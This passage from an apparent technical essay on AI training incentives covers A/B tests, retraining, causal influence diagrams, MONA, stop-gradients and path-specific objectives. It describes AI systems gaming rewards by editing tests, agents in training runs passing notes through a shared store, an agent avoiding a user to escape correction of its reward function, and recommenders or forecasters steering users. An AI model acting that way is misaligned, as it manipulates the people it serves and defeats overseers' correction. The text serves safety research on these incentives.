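|---|---|---|
| Choosing a checkpoint | Scores on fixed test tasks | None, if every task starts fresh |
| Tuning settings | Results of whole training runs | Effects on later episodes in the same run, if anything carries over |
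| A/B testing | Two versions' results with users | Effects on users and their files during the test |
| Retraining on deployed data | Records of earlier versions' work | Effects that appear before developers collect and score the records |
| Revising environments and rewards | Problems that developers notice | Anything that changes what they notice |

Cursor's training on live users combines several of these. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours that uses billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer. After the update, Cursor runs a set of tests, including its own benchmark, and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

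Both measures can register effects that appear after the reply. They make sense as measures of quality, but they might also improve if users became less demanding. How an A/B test assigns users can determine whether it rewards a version for making users less demanding. Suppose version Y scores 0.02 lower than version X on user satisfaction today, but lowers users' expectations so that their next session scores 0.05 higher.

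If each user keeps one version for the whole test, Y's users average 0.03 more than X's, and Y wins. If software picks a version at random for each session, half of each version's sessions follow a session with Y, so X and Y gain equally from the lower expectations and Y loses by 0.02. Random assignment by session works like context swapping. It also removes the benefit of good long-term effects, so a version that leaves tidy files would get no advantage from them in the comparison.

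### How strong this selection can be

Choosing one of 16 models conveys at most 4 bits of information (log₂ 16 = 4), while a million training episodes with a pass-or-fail reward can convey up to a million bits. The real figures are lower in both cases because many results are predictable or reflect chance.

A single choice among trained models can pick out a habit that training already produces fairly often, but it can't build a complicated strategy that almost no candidate has. If 1% of training runs produce a trait that always wins the comparison, the best of 16 runs has it about 15% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁶). If one run in a million produces it, the chance is only about 16 in a million.

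Repeated choices between models, as in population-based training, can shape them more than a single choice can. A company that can produce a new version every five hours can make about 1,750 release decisions a year. Each decision provides at most one bit of information. If the company rejects one version in 20, the average is about 0.29 bits per decision, or about 500 bits a year. Even a few bits matter if the trait being selected for is common among the candidates, because one bit is enough to choose between two finished models that differ mainly in how they treat users.

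Developers can influence a model much more by rewriting its reward than by choosing among checkpoints, even many times. When Cursor changed a few lines of code in Composer's reward to stop the model from avoiding edits, the new rule affected every later update.

Developers usually fix mistakes this way, but they can only respond to what they see. If they find and penalise nine out of ten obvious ways to cheat but only one out of ten subtle ways, the cheating that remains will be mostly subtle. This can happen even if no model tries to avoid detection.

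### Retraining on deployed data

A company may also fine-tune its next model on the previous model's best answers. In the simplest version, software keeps only the answers that pass a test, and the new model learns to predict those. The update treats each kept answer as if it had earned a reward of 1 and each discarded answer a reward of 0.

When a company uses a later test to select data for retraining, the scored period extends until that test. Suppose the company retrains its model on code that is still in the customer's project a month later. The original episode may have ended within minutes, but retraining rewards whatever helped the code survive. Code might survive because it is clear and useful, or because it is so tangled that people are afraid to remove it.

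Such a habit can spread quickly. If 10% of answers have it and those answers are twice as likely as others to stay in the data, the odds of an answer having it double with each round of retraining. Assuming that each new model copies the data exactly, the share rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and 64% over four rounds.

Retraining can also repeat the Q-learning agent's mistake. Suppose an earlier version of an assistant left users' projects in good order and also wrote long explanations. Users rated it highly, partly because their projects were easy to work on. If a reward model is trained on those ratings and only the replies, it may credit the long explanations for ratings that were due to the state of the projects. To separate the two effects, the reward model would need information about each project, just as the Q-learning agent would have needed a record of its previous action.

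A model can also affect later training by changing who uses it. If its outputs drive impatient customers away, the next version trains mostly on requests from patient ones. Training on these requests gives no credit to the earlier outputs. But the company may still select whichever version produced the higher ratings, as the recommender's outer loop did.

### State that leaks between episodes

Most of these effects depend on something that persists after the episode ends. In live use, that may be a user's habits or codebase. In simulated training, software is supposed to reset the environment, but shared files, package stores and caches can survive the reset.

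A cache stores the results of tool calls so that the software doesn't have to run the same call twice. *TVCache* (2026) shows that a cache can return wrong results when several attempts share it. Suppose one attempt lists the files in a folder, while another deletes a file and then asks for the same list. A simple cache returns the first attempt's list, which still includes the deleted file. *TVCache* reports that about 27% of the results such a cache reused were wrong. The paper's own cache reuses a result only if both attempts have made exactly the same tool calls up to that point. It cut the median time for a tool call by a factor of up to 6.9 without reducing the rewards that agents earned in training.

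Like notes for a later session, a leak doesn't by itself change which rewards an update credits. Methods such as GRPO are an exception when the leak connects attempts in the same group, because each attempt's baseline depends on the others' rewards.

For example, four attempts at the same bug might share a folder by mistake. If the first leaves a working patch there and the other three copy it, all four score 1 and the first attempt's advantage, its score minus the group's mean, is 0. If the first succeeds but leaves broken files that make the others fail, its advantage is +0.75. Using the group's mean as the baseline changes the objective here because the first attempt influences the other scores. Training would therefore favour hindering the other attempts, even though the reward function contains no term for them.

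OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the clearest documented leak in language-model training, in which agents in supposedly isolated training runs exchanged notes through a shared software store. More serious forms of this communication became more common as one of the runs progressed. The communication often began when an agent left itself a note as a memory aid and other agents found it.

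Ordinary credit within episodes could explain part of this, because it can reward an agent for writing notes for its own use and for reading notes that help with its task. Agents with both habits can help each other even if no update rewards helping. OpenAI believes the behaviour began when agents generalised from training in which they were allowed to work together. Its account doesn't distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI later tightened the isolation between runs and expanded its use of graders that check how a model completed a task.

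### A related experiment on a language model

No published work seems to have repeated Krueger and colleagues' tests with a language model. The closest experiment is in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, which trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to play against copies of itself. Each copy chose without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, each got 0. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

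If the model cooperates with probability q, its average score against a copy is also q, so always cooperating scores higher than always defecting. When q increases slightly, a player's own extra cooperation lowers its score by 1 point per unit of q, while the copy's extra cooperation raises it by 2. The update credits each answer only with that answer's effect on its own score, so it includes the loss of 1 but omits the gain of 2.

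In the experiment, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and software scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. If eight cooperated, each cooperator scored about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07. Training compared these scores with the group's average of 0.5, so it favoured defecting. If all 16 cooperated, each scored 1, the same as the average, so every advantage was zero and the update didn't reinforce cooperation.

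Over 70 training steps, Kimi learned to defect, and its views on decision theory, the study of rational choice, also changed. In causal decision theory, only an action's effects count, which favours defecting against a copy. In evidential decision theory, what the action indicates about the copy's choice also counts, which favours cooperating. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On a 130-question benchmark of these views, 24 answers moved from supporting only evidential theory to supporting only causal theory, and two moved the other way.

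The result matches what plain policy-gradient learners did in 2020. Kimi's choices were strongly correlated with its copies' choices, but the update gave no credit for that correlation. The experiment had no outer loop, so it didn't test whether selection among several trained versions would bring cooperation back. A closer replication would train a population of language models on such a game, keep the highest scorers after each interval, and compare the results with and without context swapping.

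## Drawing the scored window as a causal influence diagram

A list of effects and scores becomes hard to check once a training run has many outputs, several rewards and an outer loop. A *causal influence diagram* records the same analysis as a graph, so readers can follow the arrows from an output to the scores that count for it. Analysts originally used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict how a machine learning system that optimises a given objective will behave.

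### Nodes, arrows and paths

The diagram has three kinds of node:

- A square is a *decision node*, something the agent chooses, such as a reply.
- A diamond is a *utility node*, a score that counts towards the agent's objective.
- A circle is a *chance node*, which can be anything else, such as the user's mood or the contents of a file.

A solid arrow means that one thing can influence another. A dotted arrow into a square is an *information arrow*, which means the agent can see whatever the arrow starts from when it makes the decision in that square. The arrows never form a loop.

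An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if influencing X is a means to a higher score. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility:

decision → … → X → … → utility

An agent can have a control incentive on a variable only if its decision affects the variable and the variable affects its objective. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer can have a control incentive on attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the decision doesn't affect who falls ill, so the lecturer can't have a control incentive on illness.

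The formal definition imagines changing X alone. Let d be some other decision, and let U(X_d) be the total utility if X took the value it would have had under d while everything else about the actual decision stayed the same. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some situation and some d give

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

In the earlier example of the request for "a report on sales", let X be the user's state after the first reply (what the user knows, wants and feels), and assume that the first reply affects the second score only through X. Asking which year the user means scores 0.3 on the first reply and 0.9 on the second, while guessing scores 0.6 and then 0.2. If both scores count in full, the best first reply is to ask, for a total of 1.2. If the assistant asked but X were what a guess would have produced, the total would be 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Changing X changes the total,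 so there is a control incentive on X. If only the first score counts, the best reply is to guess, which scores 0.6 whatever X is, so there is no control incentive on X.

Side effects don't qualify. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car, which has no effect on the payout. The server crash that followed the quick patch in an earlier example is also a side effect, because no path leads from the crash to a reward.

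### Which scores belong to which decision

A language model makes a decision at every token or turn, so whoever draws the diagram has to choose which utilities belong to which decision. Carlsmith's game, in which each day's agent either takes 1 point or gives 10 to the next day's agent, shows how much this matters:

| Representation | Points that count for today's choice | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|
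| One agent owns every day's choice and points | Today's and all later days' | Give |
| A separate agent for each day owns that day's points | Today's | Take |
| A single decision sets the weights that all days share | Every day's | Give |

In Krueger and colleagues' version of the game, plain policy-gradient learners learned to take, as the diagram with separate agents predicts. If the engineers had treated the whole run as one episode and used the undiscounted return, the diagram with one agent would have been right.

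A diagram with one agent works for any training run that credits each output with the return from that output to the end of the episode, as Cursor does with Composer's final reward. The diagram also includes rewards that arrived before a decision, but these add no incentive for that decision, because no path leads from it to an earlier reward. If outputs are credited over different windows, a one-agent diagram can show incentives that the update doesn't create.

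It can also miss incentives, because it assumes the agent will make its later decisions optimally. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a rule for such diagrams. If every path from a node to a utility passes through the agent's own later actions, the only reason to influence that node is to make it more informative. Under this rule, a summary that affects the reward only through later actions can serve only to inform them. But, as described earlier, training could favour a summary that omits the instruction not to edit the tests, because the model might obey that instruction if it read it. An optimal agent that could gain by editing the tests would edit them whether or not the summary included the instruction.

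Using separate agents avoids this problem and lets each output have its own scored window. A practical method is to draw one diagram per output, with the scores in that output's window as diamonds and every other output and score as a circle. The one-decision criterion then applies. Everitt, Carey and colleagues mention a similar step, fixing the policy for later decisions to reduce many decisions to one.

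The same reward-tampering paper shows how ownership can determine whether an agent resists correction. Its agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The reward function wrongly favours rocks, and a user will correct it if the agent walks past. At each step, the agent plans using its current reward function. If it expects later versions of itself to follow whatever reward function they then have, it can gain by avoiding the user, so it keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current reward function will guide all its later decisions, avoiding the user brings no benefit, so it passes the user, has its reward function corrected and ends up collecting diamonds, as intended.

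Drawing the decisions as separate agents doesn't show that they all come from the same weights. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) represents this with an extra node for the rule behind each decision. If one rule governs several decisions, its node has an arrow to each of them.

Their example is a driver who passes two identical exits and can't remember whether one has already gone by. The first exit pays 0, the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. Separate agents would continue at the first exit and leave at the second, for a payoff of 4. A driver with a single rule can't do this. If the driver exits with probability e and continues with probability c = 1 − e, the average payoff is

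4ce + c²

which is highest at e = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. Policy-gradient training with one weight for both exits and the payoff as the final reward would follow the gradient of this same average. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), finding the best policy for a forgetful agent always means maximising a polynomial like this one.

A language model is rarely as lost as this driver, because it can tell from the earlier text where it is. An agent that remembers all its past decisions and observations can't be absent-minded in this sense, as Fox and colleagues note, though an agent working from a poor summary could be. Even when the model has a full memory, an update at one token changes the weights that produce every other token, which a diagram with separate agents doesn't show.

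Drawing the weights as a single decision does show it, and suits an outer loop that compares whole models. For an ordinary update, this diagram can include effects that the update ignores. In Carlsmith's game, it includes the weights' effect on what each day inherits, which the policy gradient omits.

Researchers don't yet have a control-incentive criterion that handles many decisions together. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) announced a second part on multiple actions and agents, but *Agent Incentives* and Ward and colleagues' paper still cover only one decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) solved the related problem of when observing X can help a decision, for a class of diagrams with several decisions, but left control incentives for later work. Part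 of the difficulty is that a later decision can make an earlier one unnecessary. For example, if the score is 1 when the final decision matches a random bit, an earlier decision could observe the bit and pass it on, but this gains nothing if the final decision can find out the bit anyway.

With several agents, analysts usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) defines these equilibria for causal diagrams. Fox and colleagues show that forgetful agents may have no equilibrium if they randomise separately at each decision.

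### Three diagrams of a two-turn conversation

Suppose a reward model scores each reply by reading it together with the message it answers. The main chain of events in a two-turn conversation is:

request ⇢ first reply → user's state → second message ⇢ second reply

The dotted arrows are information arrows. The first score has arrows from the request and the first reply, and the second score has arrows from the second message and the second reply.

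**Next-token loss.** The conversation already exists, so the text of both replies is drawn as circles. The squares are the model's predictions, and each has one diamond, the negative of its loss. The user's state influenced the second message and therefore the losses on later text, but no arrow leads from a prediction to the user. If the squares instead represent the model's computation at each token, more arrows run through the hidden states to later losses, but these don't pass through the user either.

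When each response gets its own reward, the first reply still affects the user's state, which affects the second score. But the second score belongs to the second reply's episode, so the first reply's diagram shows it as a circle.

With a two-turn return, both scores are diamonds for the first reply, and a path runs from that reply through the user's state and the second message to the second score.

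| Training | Diamonds for the first output | Control incentive on the user's state? |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | Its own loss (and later losses, if the decision is the computation) | No |
| One reward per response | First score | No |
| Two-turn return | Both scores | Possible |

When each response gets its own reward, whether a control incentive is possible within a single turn depends on who gives the score. If the user rates the reply after reading it, an arrow runs from the user's state to the first score, so a control incentive is possible and flattery could raise that score immediately.

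With the two-turn return, the path doesn't distinguish a useful question from an attempt to steer the user towards an easier request. The second score can separate them if a judge compares the second reply with what the user wanted at the start, which the first reply can't affect. The user's state then affects the score only through the model's second reply. By the rule for one agent, the only remaining reason to influence the user's state is to get more information, such as the year. Even that isn't always harmless, since Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate a user to learn more.

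### MONA's theorem

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use the criterion to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which shortens the window on purpose. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later.

Let aᵢ be the action at step i and sᵢ the state it leads to. In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, each state influences its own reward and the next state, and every reward from step i onwards is a diamond. MONA's diagram has the same chain of states, but the only diamonds for aᵢ are the immediate reward rᵢᴵ and the approval rᵢᴬ. Theorem 3.1 gives the result:

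| When taking action aᵢ | Control incentive | No control incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | sᵢ, …, s_T and rᵢ, …, r_T | – |
| MONA agent | sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ | sᵢ₊₁, …, s_T and rᵢ₊₁, …, r_T |

T is the last step. The proof looks for paths. For any later step j, ordinary training has the path

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

so the criterion allows a control incentive on every state and reward along it. Under MONA, the paths that count are aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴵ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴬ. Later rewards are not utilities for aᵢ and don't lead to any, so no later state lies on a path that counts.

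The negative half of the theorem can rule an incentive out, but the positive half shows only that the diagram *allows* one. The negative half also depends on the approval being a forecast. If the overseer waited to see what happened next, an arrow from sᵢ₊₁ to the approval would create a path through the later state. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, approval based on outcomes could bring back multi-step cheating.

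MONA leaves the agent an incentive to influence the overseer, for instance by making an action look more useful than it is. In a chat, sᵢ might include the user's immediate reaction, so an incentive to please the user can also remain. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a MONA agent will never carry out a plan whose benefit comes several steps later, because an action that scores well immediately may happen to set up such a plan.

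### What a path does not establish

A path doesn't show how strong an incentive is. In the sales example, training favours guessing the year when γ = 0.4 and asking when γ = 0.8, yet the two-turn diagram is the same in both cases. An arrow means only that one thing can influence another, and the actual influence might be zero.

The criterion also assumes optimal decisions. Carey and colleagues describe incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict behaviour, which works if the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive may be present where there is a path, but the learning algorithm might never reveal it and the model might never pursue it. A missing path doesn't rule out a behaviour either. Some Q-learning agents learned to give points away even though no path led from giving to a reward in their window.

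Diagrams can mislead when the score comes from a learned model. Everitt, Carey and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and might change users' opinions to get more clicks. They suggest rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user, which removes the path from changed opinions to the score. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that this depends on how the model was trained. If it learned from past users' clicks, its predictions may already reflect how posts changed those users' opinions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues say that the model must predict what the *original* user would click, but the diagram doesn't show whether it does.

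The reward model described earlier, which predicts whether a user will stay subscribed, raises the same problem. This is because its diagram has an arrow from the reply to the predicted score but no path through the user. Kenton and colleagues therefore add nodes for how each part of the system works. Arrows can then run from how users respond to how the reward model scores replies, and from there to the policy.

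They find a similar trap in methods where an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts their rewards, much as PPO's value function does. The actor's immediate objective is the critic's prediction, and the path from the action to that prediction doesn't pass through the state that results from the action. On its own, the actor therefore seems to have no incentive to influence that state, although the actor and critic together do try to influence it. Drawing them as one agent, with the real reward as its utility, restores the path through the state.

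An outer loop needs its own decision node. In the earlier A/B test, where each user keeps one version, the choice of version is a square and users' satisfaction over the whole test is its diamond. A path runs from the version through users' expectations to their later satisfaction, even if the diagram for each update has no such path.

This square represents a decision by the process that trains and selects models, not by the released model. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Similarly, a model with frozen weights generally wouldn't adapt, but the training and selection process would.

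Stop-gradients are awkward to draw because arrows represent effects in the world, while a stop-gradient changes only the update. In Wu and colleagues' myopic training, the computation at one token still affected later losses, but the update ignored that effect. Deleting the arrow would wrongly imply that the computation had no effect on later losses. A more accurate diagram for that computation keeps the arrow and shows each later loss as a circle.

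This works when the update ignores a score completely. On the log-probability route, an output gets credit for a score through every path that connects them, so the score either counts or it doesn't. Derivatives follow individual paths, so a stop-gradient can block one path to a loss while leaving another open. When that happens, the diagram needs a mark on the blocked path, as it does for path-specific objectives, which count only the effects along chosen paths.

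## Using stop-gradients and removed paths to withhold credit

Designers can deliberately block the path through which an effect would earn the model credit, even when the effect occurs within the episode. This is more selective than shortening the scored window, which withholds credit for everything after the cutoff. Designers can either put a stop-gradient on the effect, as myopic training does with a transformer's hidden states, or compute the score as if the effect had not happened.

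### A forecast that changes its own outcome

Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecast *p* that a concert will sell out. Readers buy sooner if they expect the tickets to run out, so the true chance is q = 0.3 + 0.5p. If the score is the squared error, the average loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. The second is the loss that even a perfect forecast has, and it shrinks as the result becomes more predictable. Substituting for q reduces the expression to 0.3 − 0.1p, so a higher forecast always scores better. With a stop-gradient on q, the derivative is instead 2(p − q), which equals p − 0.6.

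| | Full gradient | Stop-gradient on q |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss | −0.1 | p − 0.6 |
| Final forecast p | 1 | 0.6 |
| True chance q | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Loss from inaccuracy | 0.04 | 0 |
| Loss from unpredictability | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Total loss | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The stop-gradient produces an accurate forecast with a worse score. The forecast still influences the concert, but training doesn't reward the model for that influence. The chance of selling out is 60%, compared with 30% if the forecast were zero.

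Ordinary training often includes this stop-gradient without anyone adding it. Once the result is known, the software records it as 0 or 1 and differentiates the squared error with that number held fixed. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out that policy gradients would bring the incentive back. If the model samples a forecast and the reward is the negative of the loss, a forecast of 1 earns −0.20 on average and a forecast of 0.6 earns −0.24. The gradient through the log-probability of the sampled forecast then favours 1.

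### Where training settles

A forecast is a *fixed point* if it equals the true chance once people have reacted to it. Oesterheld and colleagues study strictly proper scoring rules, such as squared error, under which only an honest forecast gets the best expected score if forecasts can't affect events. They prove that when forecasts do affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, under fairly mild assumptions. A specially designed scoring rule can bring that forecast as close to a fixed point as the designer likes when an event has two possible outcomes, but no rule can guarantee this for three or more.

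With a stop-gradient, training can settle only at a fixed point. One way to reach one is to repeatedly retrain the model fully on the results of its last forecast. Starting from 0, the concert forecasts would be 0, 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, halving the distance to 0.6 each time. This works from any starting point if a change in the forecast always moves the true chance by at most a fixed fraction, below 1, of that change.

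Small gradient steps can also converge when people react strongly against a forecast. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, for two outcomes, small steps from a nearby forecast converge to a fixed point if the slope of q there is below 1, which includes any negative slope. Suppose people avoid a restaurant that they expect to be full, and the slope is −1.5 at a fixed point of 0.5. Full retraining from 0.52 gives 0.47, then 0.545, and the swings keep growing. A small step from 0.52 moves the forecast closer to 0.5.

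There can be several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The formula that maps the forecast to the chance of a run has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Its slope is below 1 at 10% and 90% but above 1 at 60%, so small steps from below 60% lead to 10% and small steps from above it lead to 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, and the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive. If training uses squared error and counts the full gradient, the best forecast is a certain run. That forecast makes a run about 95% likely and has a loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 at either of the two stable forecasts.

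Treutlein and Hudson consider the stop-gradient safer for forecasters that can influence events, because it yields honest forecasts and doesn't choose among fixed points (forecasts that stay true after people react to them) to serve a goal. But they warn that such a forecaster may still optimise outcomes in order to find a fixed point. For example, if readers' reactions made every moderate forecast false, a capable model searching for a fixed point might choose a forecast so alarming that it brought about the outcome it predicted. They conclude that the safest forecasters would predict only things they can't influence.

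### Performative stability

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) generalises the problem to any model whose use changes the data. A model is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data its own use produces. It is *performatively optimal* if it does at least as well as any other model when each is judged on the data its own use produces. In the concert example, 0.6 is stable and 1 is optimal. A forecast scored by a strictly proper rule is stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

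The gap between the stable and optimal forecasts grows with the model's influence. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. The chance is 70% plus some fraction of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. If the fraction is 0.1, the stable forecast is about 72% and the optimal one is 75%. If it is 0.25, the stable forecast is about 77% and the optimal one is 90%, but the true chance of heads after the optimal forecast is only 80%.

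Repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount) and the data don't change too much when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

A stable model can also be a poor one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always make forecasts that are accurate on average, however people react. But these forecasts can have the worst possible loss. In one example, any forecast up to 50% makes the event one percentage point more likely than forecast, and any higher forecast makes it one point less likely. Choosing at random between 50% and very slightly more is accurate on average, but its expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest any forecast can have in this example.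 A forecast of 0% or 100% has an expected squared error of only 0.01.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer events as well as forecast them accurately. A 2026 review, *When Predictions Shape Reality*, similarly warns that retraining a model until it is stable may defeat the model's purpose, since many models exist to change the future, for instance by preventing a disease. These are good reasons to avoid a stop-gradient when the loss reflects which outcomes people want. Squared error doesn't reflect this, because it rewards making any outcome certain, even a bank run.

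### How the incentive can return

A stop-gradient removes credit only from the update that contains it. Oesterheld and colleagues note that choosing training settings by total score would favour learning algorithms that steer outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) adds that a model might itself search for the forecast with the best expected score. It might also learn to seek good scores from historical data, which it can't affect, and then steer events to get them once people act on its forecasts.

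Hudson tested a different remedy, which scores each of two competing predictors by its accuracy minus the other's. In the concert example, subtracting a second forecaster's loss cancels the q(1 − q) term, the part of the loss a forecaster can reduce by making the result more predictable.

In the experiment, a small model predicted the outcomes of eight possible actions, and a simulated user chose among them based on those predictions. When the gradient passed through the user's choice, the model learned to steer the user towards predictable actions. Its predictions became less accurate across all eight actions, and the user's results plateaued early. Removing that gradient reduced the steering in a model that had already learned it. Competition between two different predictions from the same model reduced the steering faster and further.

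### Scoring an agent as if a variable had not responded

A stop-gradient can't select paths on the log-probability route, so the designer has to change the reward itself. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes scoring the agent as if a chosen variable had not responded to its actions.

They call a variable *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs may be delicate because there is no agreed ranking of beliefs to reward. The price of a share may be delicate because the law forbids manipulating it. If Z is the delicate variable, *a* is the agent's action and *ā* is a default action, the agent maximises

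E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where Z_ā is the value Z would have had after the default action. An ordinary agent maximises E[U(a, Z_a)], so it also gains from changing Z. In the diagram for the new objective, no path runs from the action to Z, and the agent therefore has no control incentive on Z. By a theorem of Ward and colleagues, it also can't count as changing Z intentionally, under their definition of intention.

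The path-specific objective uses a default value for the variable, whereas a stop-gradient keeps its true value. If the default in the concert example is a forecast of 0, the path-specific objective trains the model to forecast 30%. That forecast would be correct if the default were published, but publishing 30% would raise the true chance to 45%.

### The barging example

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the objective with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path, beside a river.

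| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward of 1, and the episode ends | Reward of 1, and the episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward of 10, and the episode ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river, for a reward of 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and then takes the short way, earning a total of 10. The path-specific agent is scored as if the person stays where they are. Under that scoring, barging doesn't open the short way, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

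In a version where the agent acted at random 10% of the time, it sometimes barged by accident and then took the short way. Its average reward was 1.43. With 11 subtracted for each barge, its average was 0.9 and the ordinary agent's was −1. A designer could put that penalty in the reward here, but the path-specific objective is meant for cases where nobody knows the right penalty.

### Why a penalty gives a different incentive

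Penalising a change gives the agent a reason to prevent it, even when the change has nothing to do with the agent. Suppose a user's interest in politics would grow from 0.3 to 0.5 under a varied news feed. A feed full of politics would raise it to 0.9, and a feed without politics would keep it at 0.3. Later clicks equal the user's final interest:

| Feed | Clicks now | Later clicks | Ordinary total | Total minus twice the change in interest | Total if interest is set to 0.5 |
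|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Full of politics | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| No politics | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training favours the feed full of politics. The penalty favours hiding politics so that the user's interest in it doesn't grow. The path-specific objective favours the varied feed, because the agent gets no reward for raising or lowering that interest.

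Measuring the penalty from 0.5 instead of 0.3 would also favour the varied feed. But if a friend then got the user interested in politics, the penalised agent would have a reason to undo the friend's influence. A stop-gradient, like the path-specific objective, removes the credit for causing a change without rewarding the model for preventing one.

### The recommender experiment

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also used the simulated news recommender in which context swapping had failed. They treated users' tastes as delicate but not users' loyalty, reasoning that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They made the cut in the outer loop. Population-based training ranked the recommenders by how they would have scored if users' tastes had followed a default course, which they estimated in three ways:

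- The tastes stayed as they were at the start.
- The tastes changed as they would have under random recommendations.
- Each user's favourite topic became slightly more popular with that user at every step.

All three versions slowed the change in tastes over 100 repeated runs, with little effect on accuracy or on how loyalty changed. Random recommendations worked slightly better than the other two defaults. The extra calculation increased training time by less than 15%.

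Context swapping reduced the change in tastes at first but increased it by the end. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt interpret context swapping as a restricted form of their method, in which other copies of the environment supply the default. Each recommender eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive to change tastes but doesn't remove it.

Tastes still changed under every method, and even under random recommendations, because the simulation builds this in. A path-specific objective makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. This differs from performative stability. One experiment can show that a variable is unstable, but proving stability is much harder.

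### What a designer must know to place a cut

The designer first has to decide what the delicate variable includes. In the earlier request for "a report on sales", suppose the designer treats everything about the user's state as delicate and makes guessing the default. Asking which year the user means then gets no credit for obtaining the year. As calculated earlier, its total falls to 0.5, below the 0.8 for guessing, so training favours guessing. To keep that credit, the designer would have to separate what the user has told the assistant from what the user wants or feels. Deciding which of these the assistant may influence is partly an ethical choice.

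The designer also needs a way to observe the delicate variable, which is difficult when that variable is a belief, and a default value for it that doesn't depend on the agent's action. If the default tastes came from users who had already seen the agent's recommendations, the agent would again have an incentive to change users' tastes.

Experiments can't generally provide all the data needed to compute a path-specific score. Over several steps, a good recommendation might make a user more loyal, and the loyal user might then read more and develop new tastes. The score depends on how much a user with the new loyalty but the old tastes would click, and no such user exists. A simulator can calculate those clicks because it can change loyalty while holding tastes fixed. With real users, the designer has to rely on a causal model and its assumptions.

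### Side effects and shutdown

Even with a well-placed cut, training can still indirectly reward a harmful effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising. An agent scored on the user's original views would still choose that content because it is interesting.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) objects to definitions of incentive that count such influence only as an "accidental side-effect". Its broader definition covers how the environment actually responds, whether or not the training objective takes that response into account. The narrower definitions help identify what an update credits, but someone deciding whether to release the recommender needs the broader one, because the user ends up radicalised even if the influence is a side-effect.

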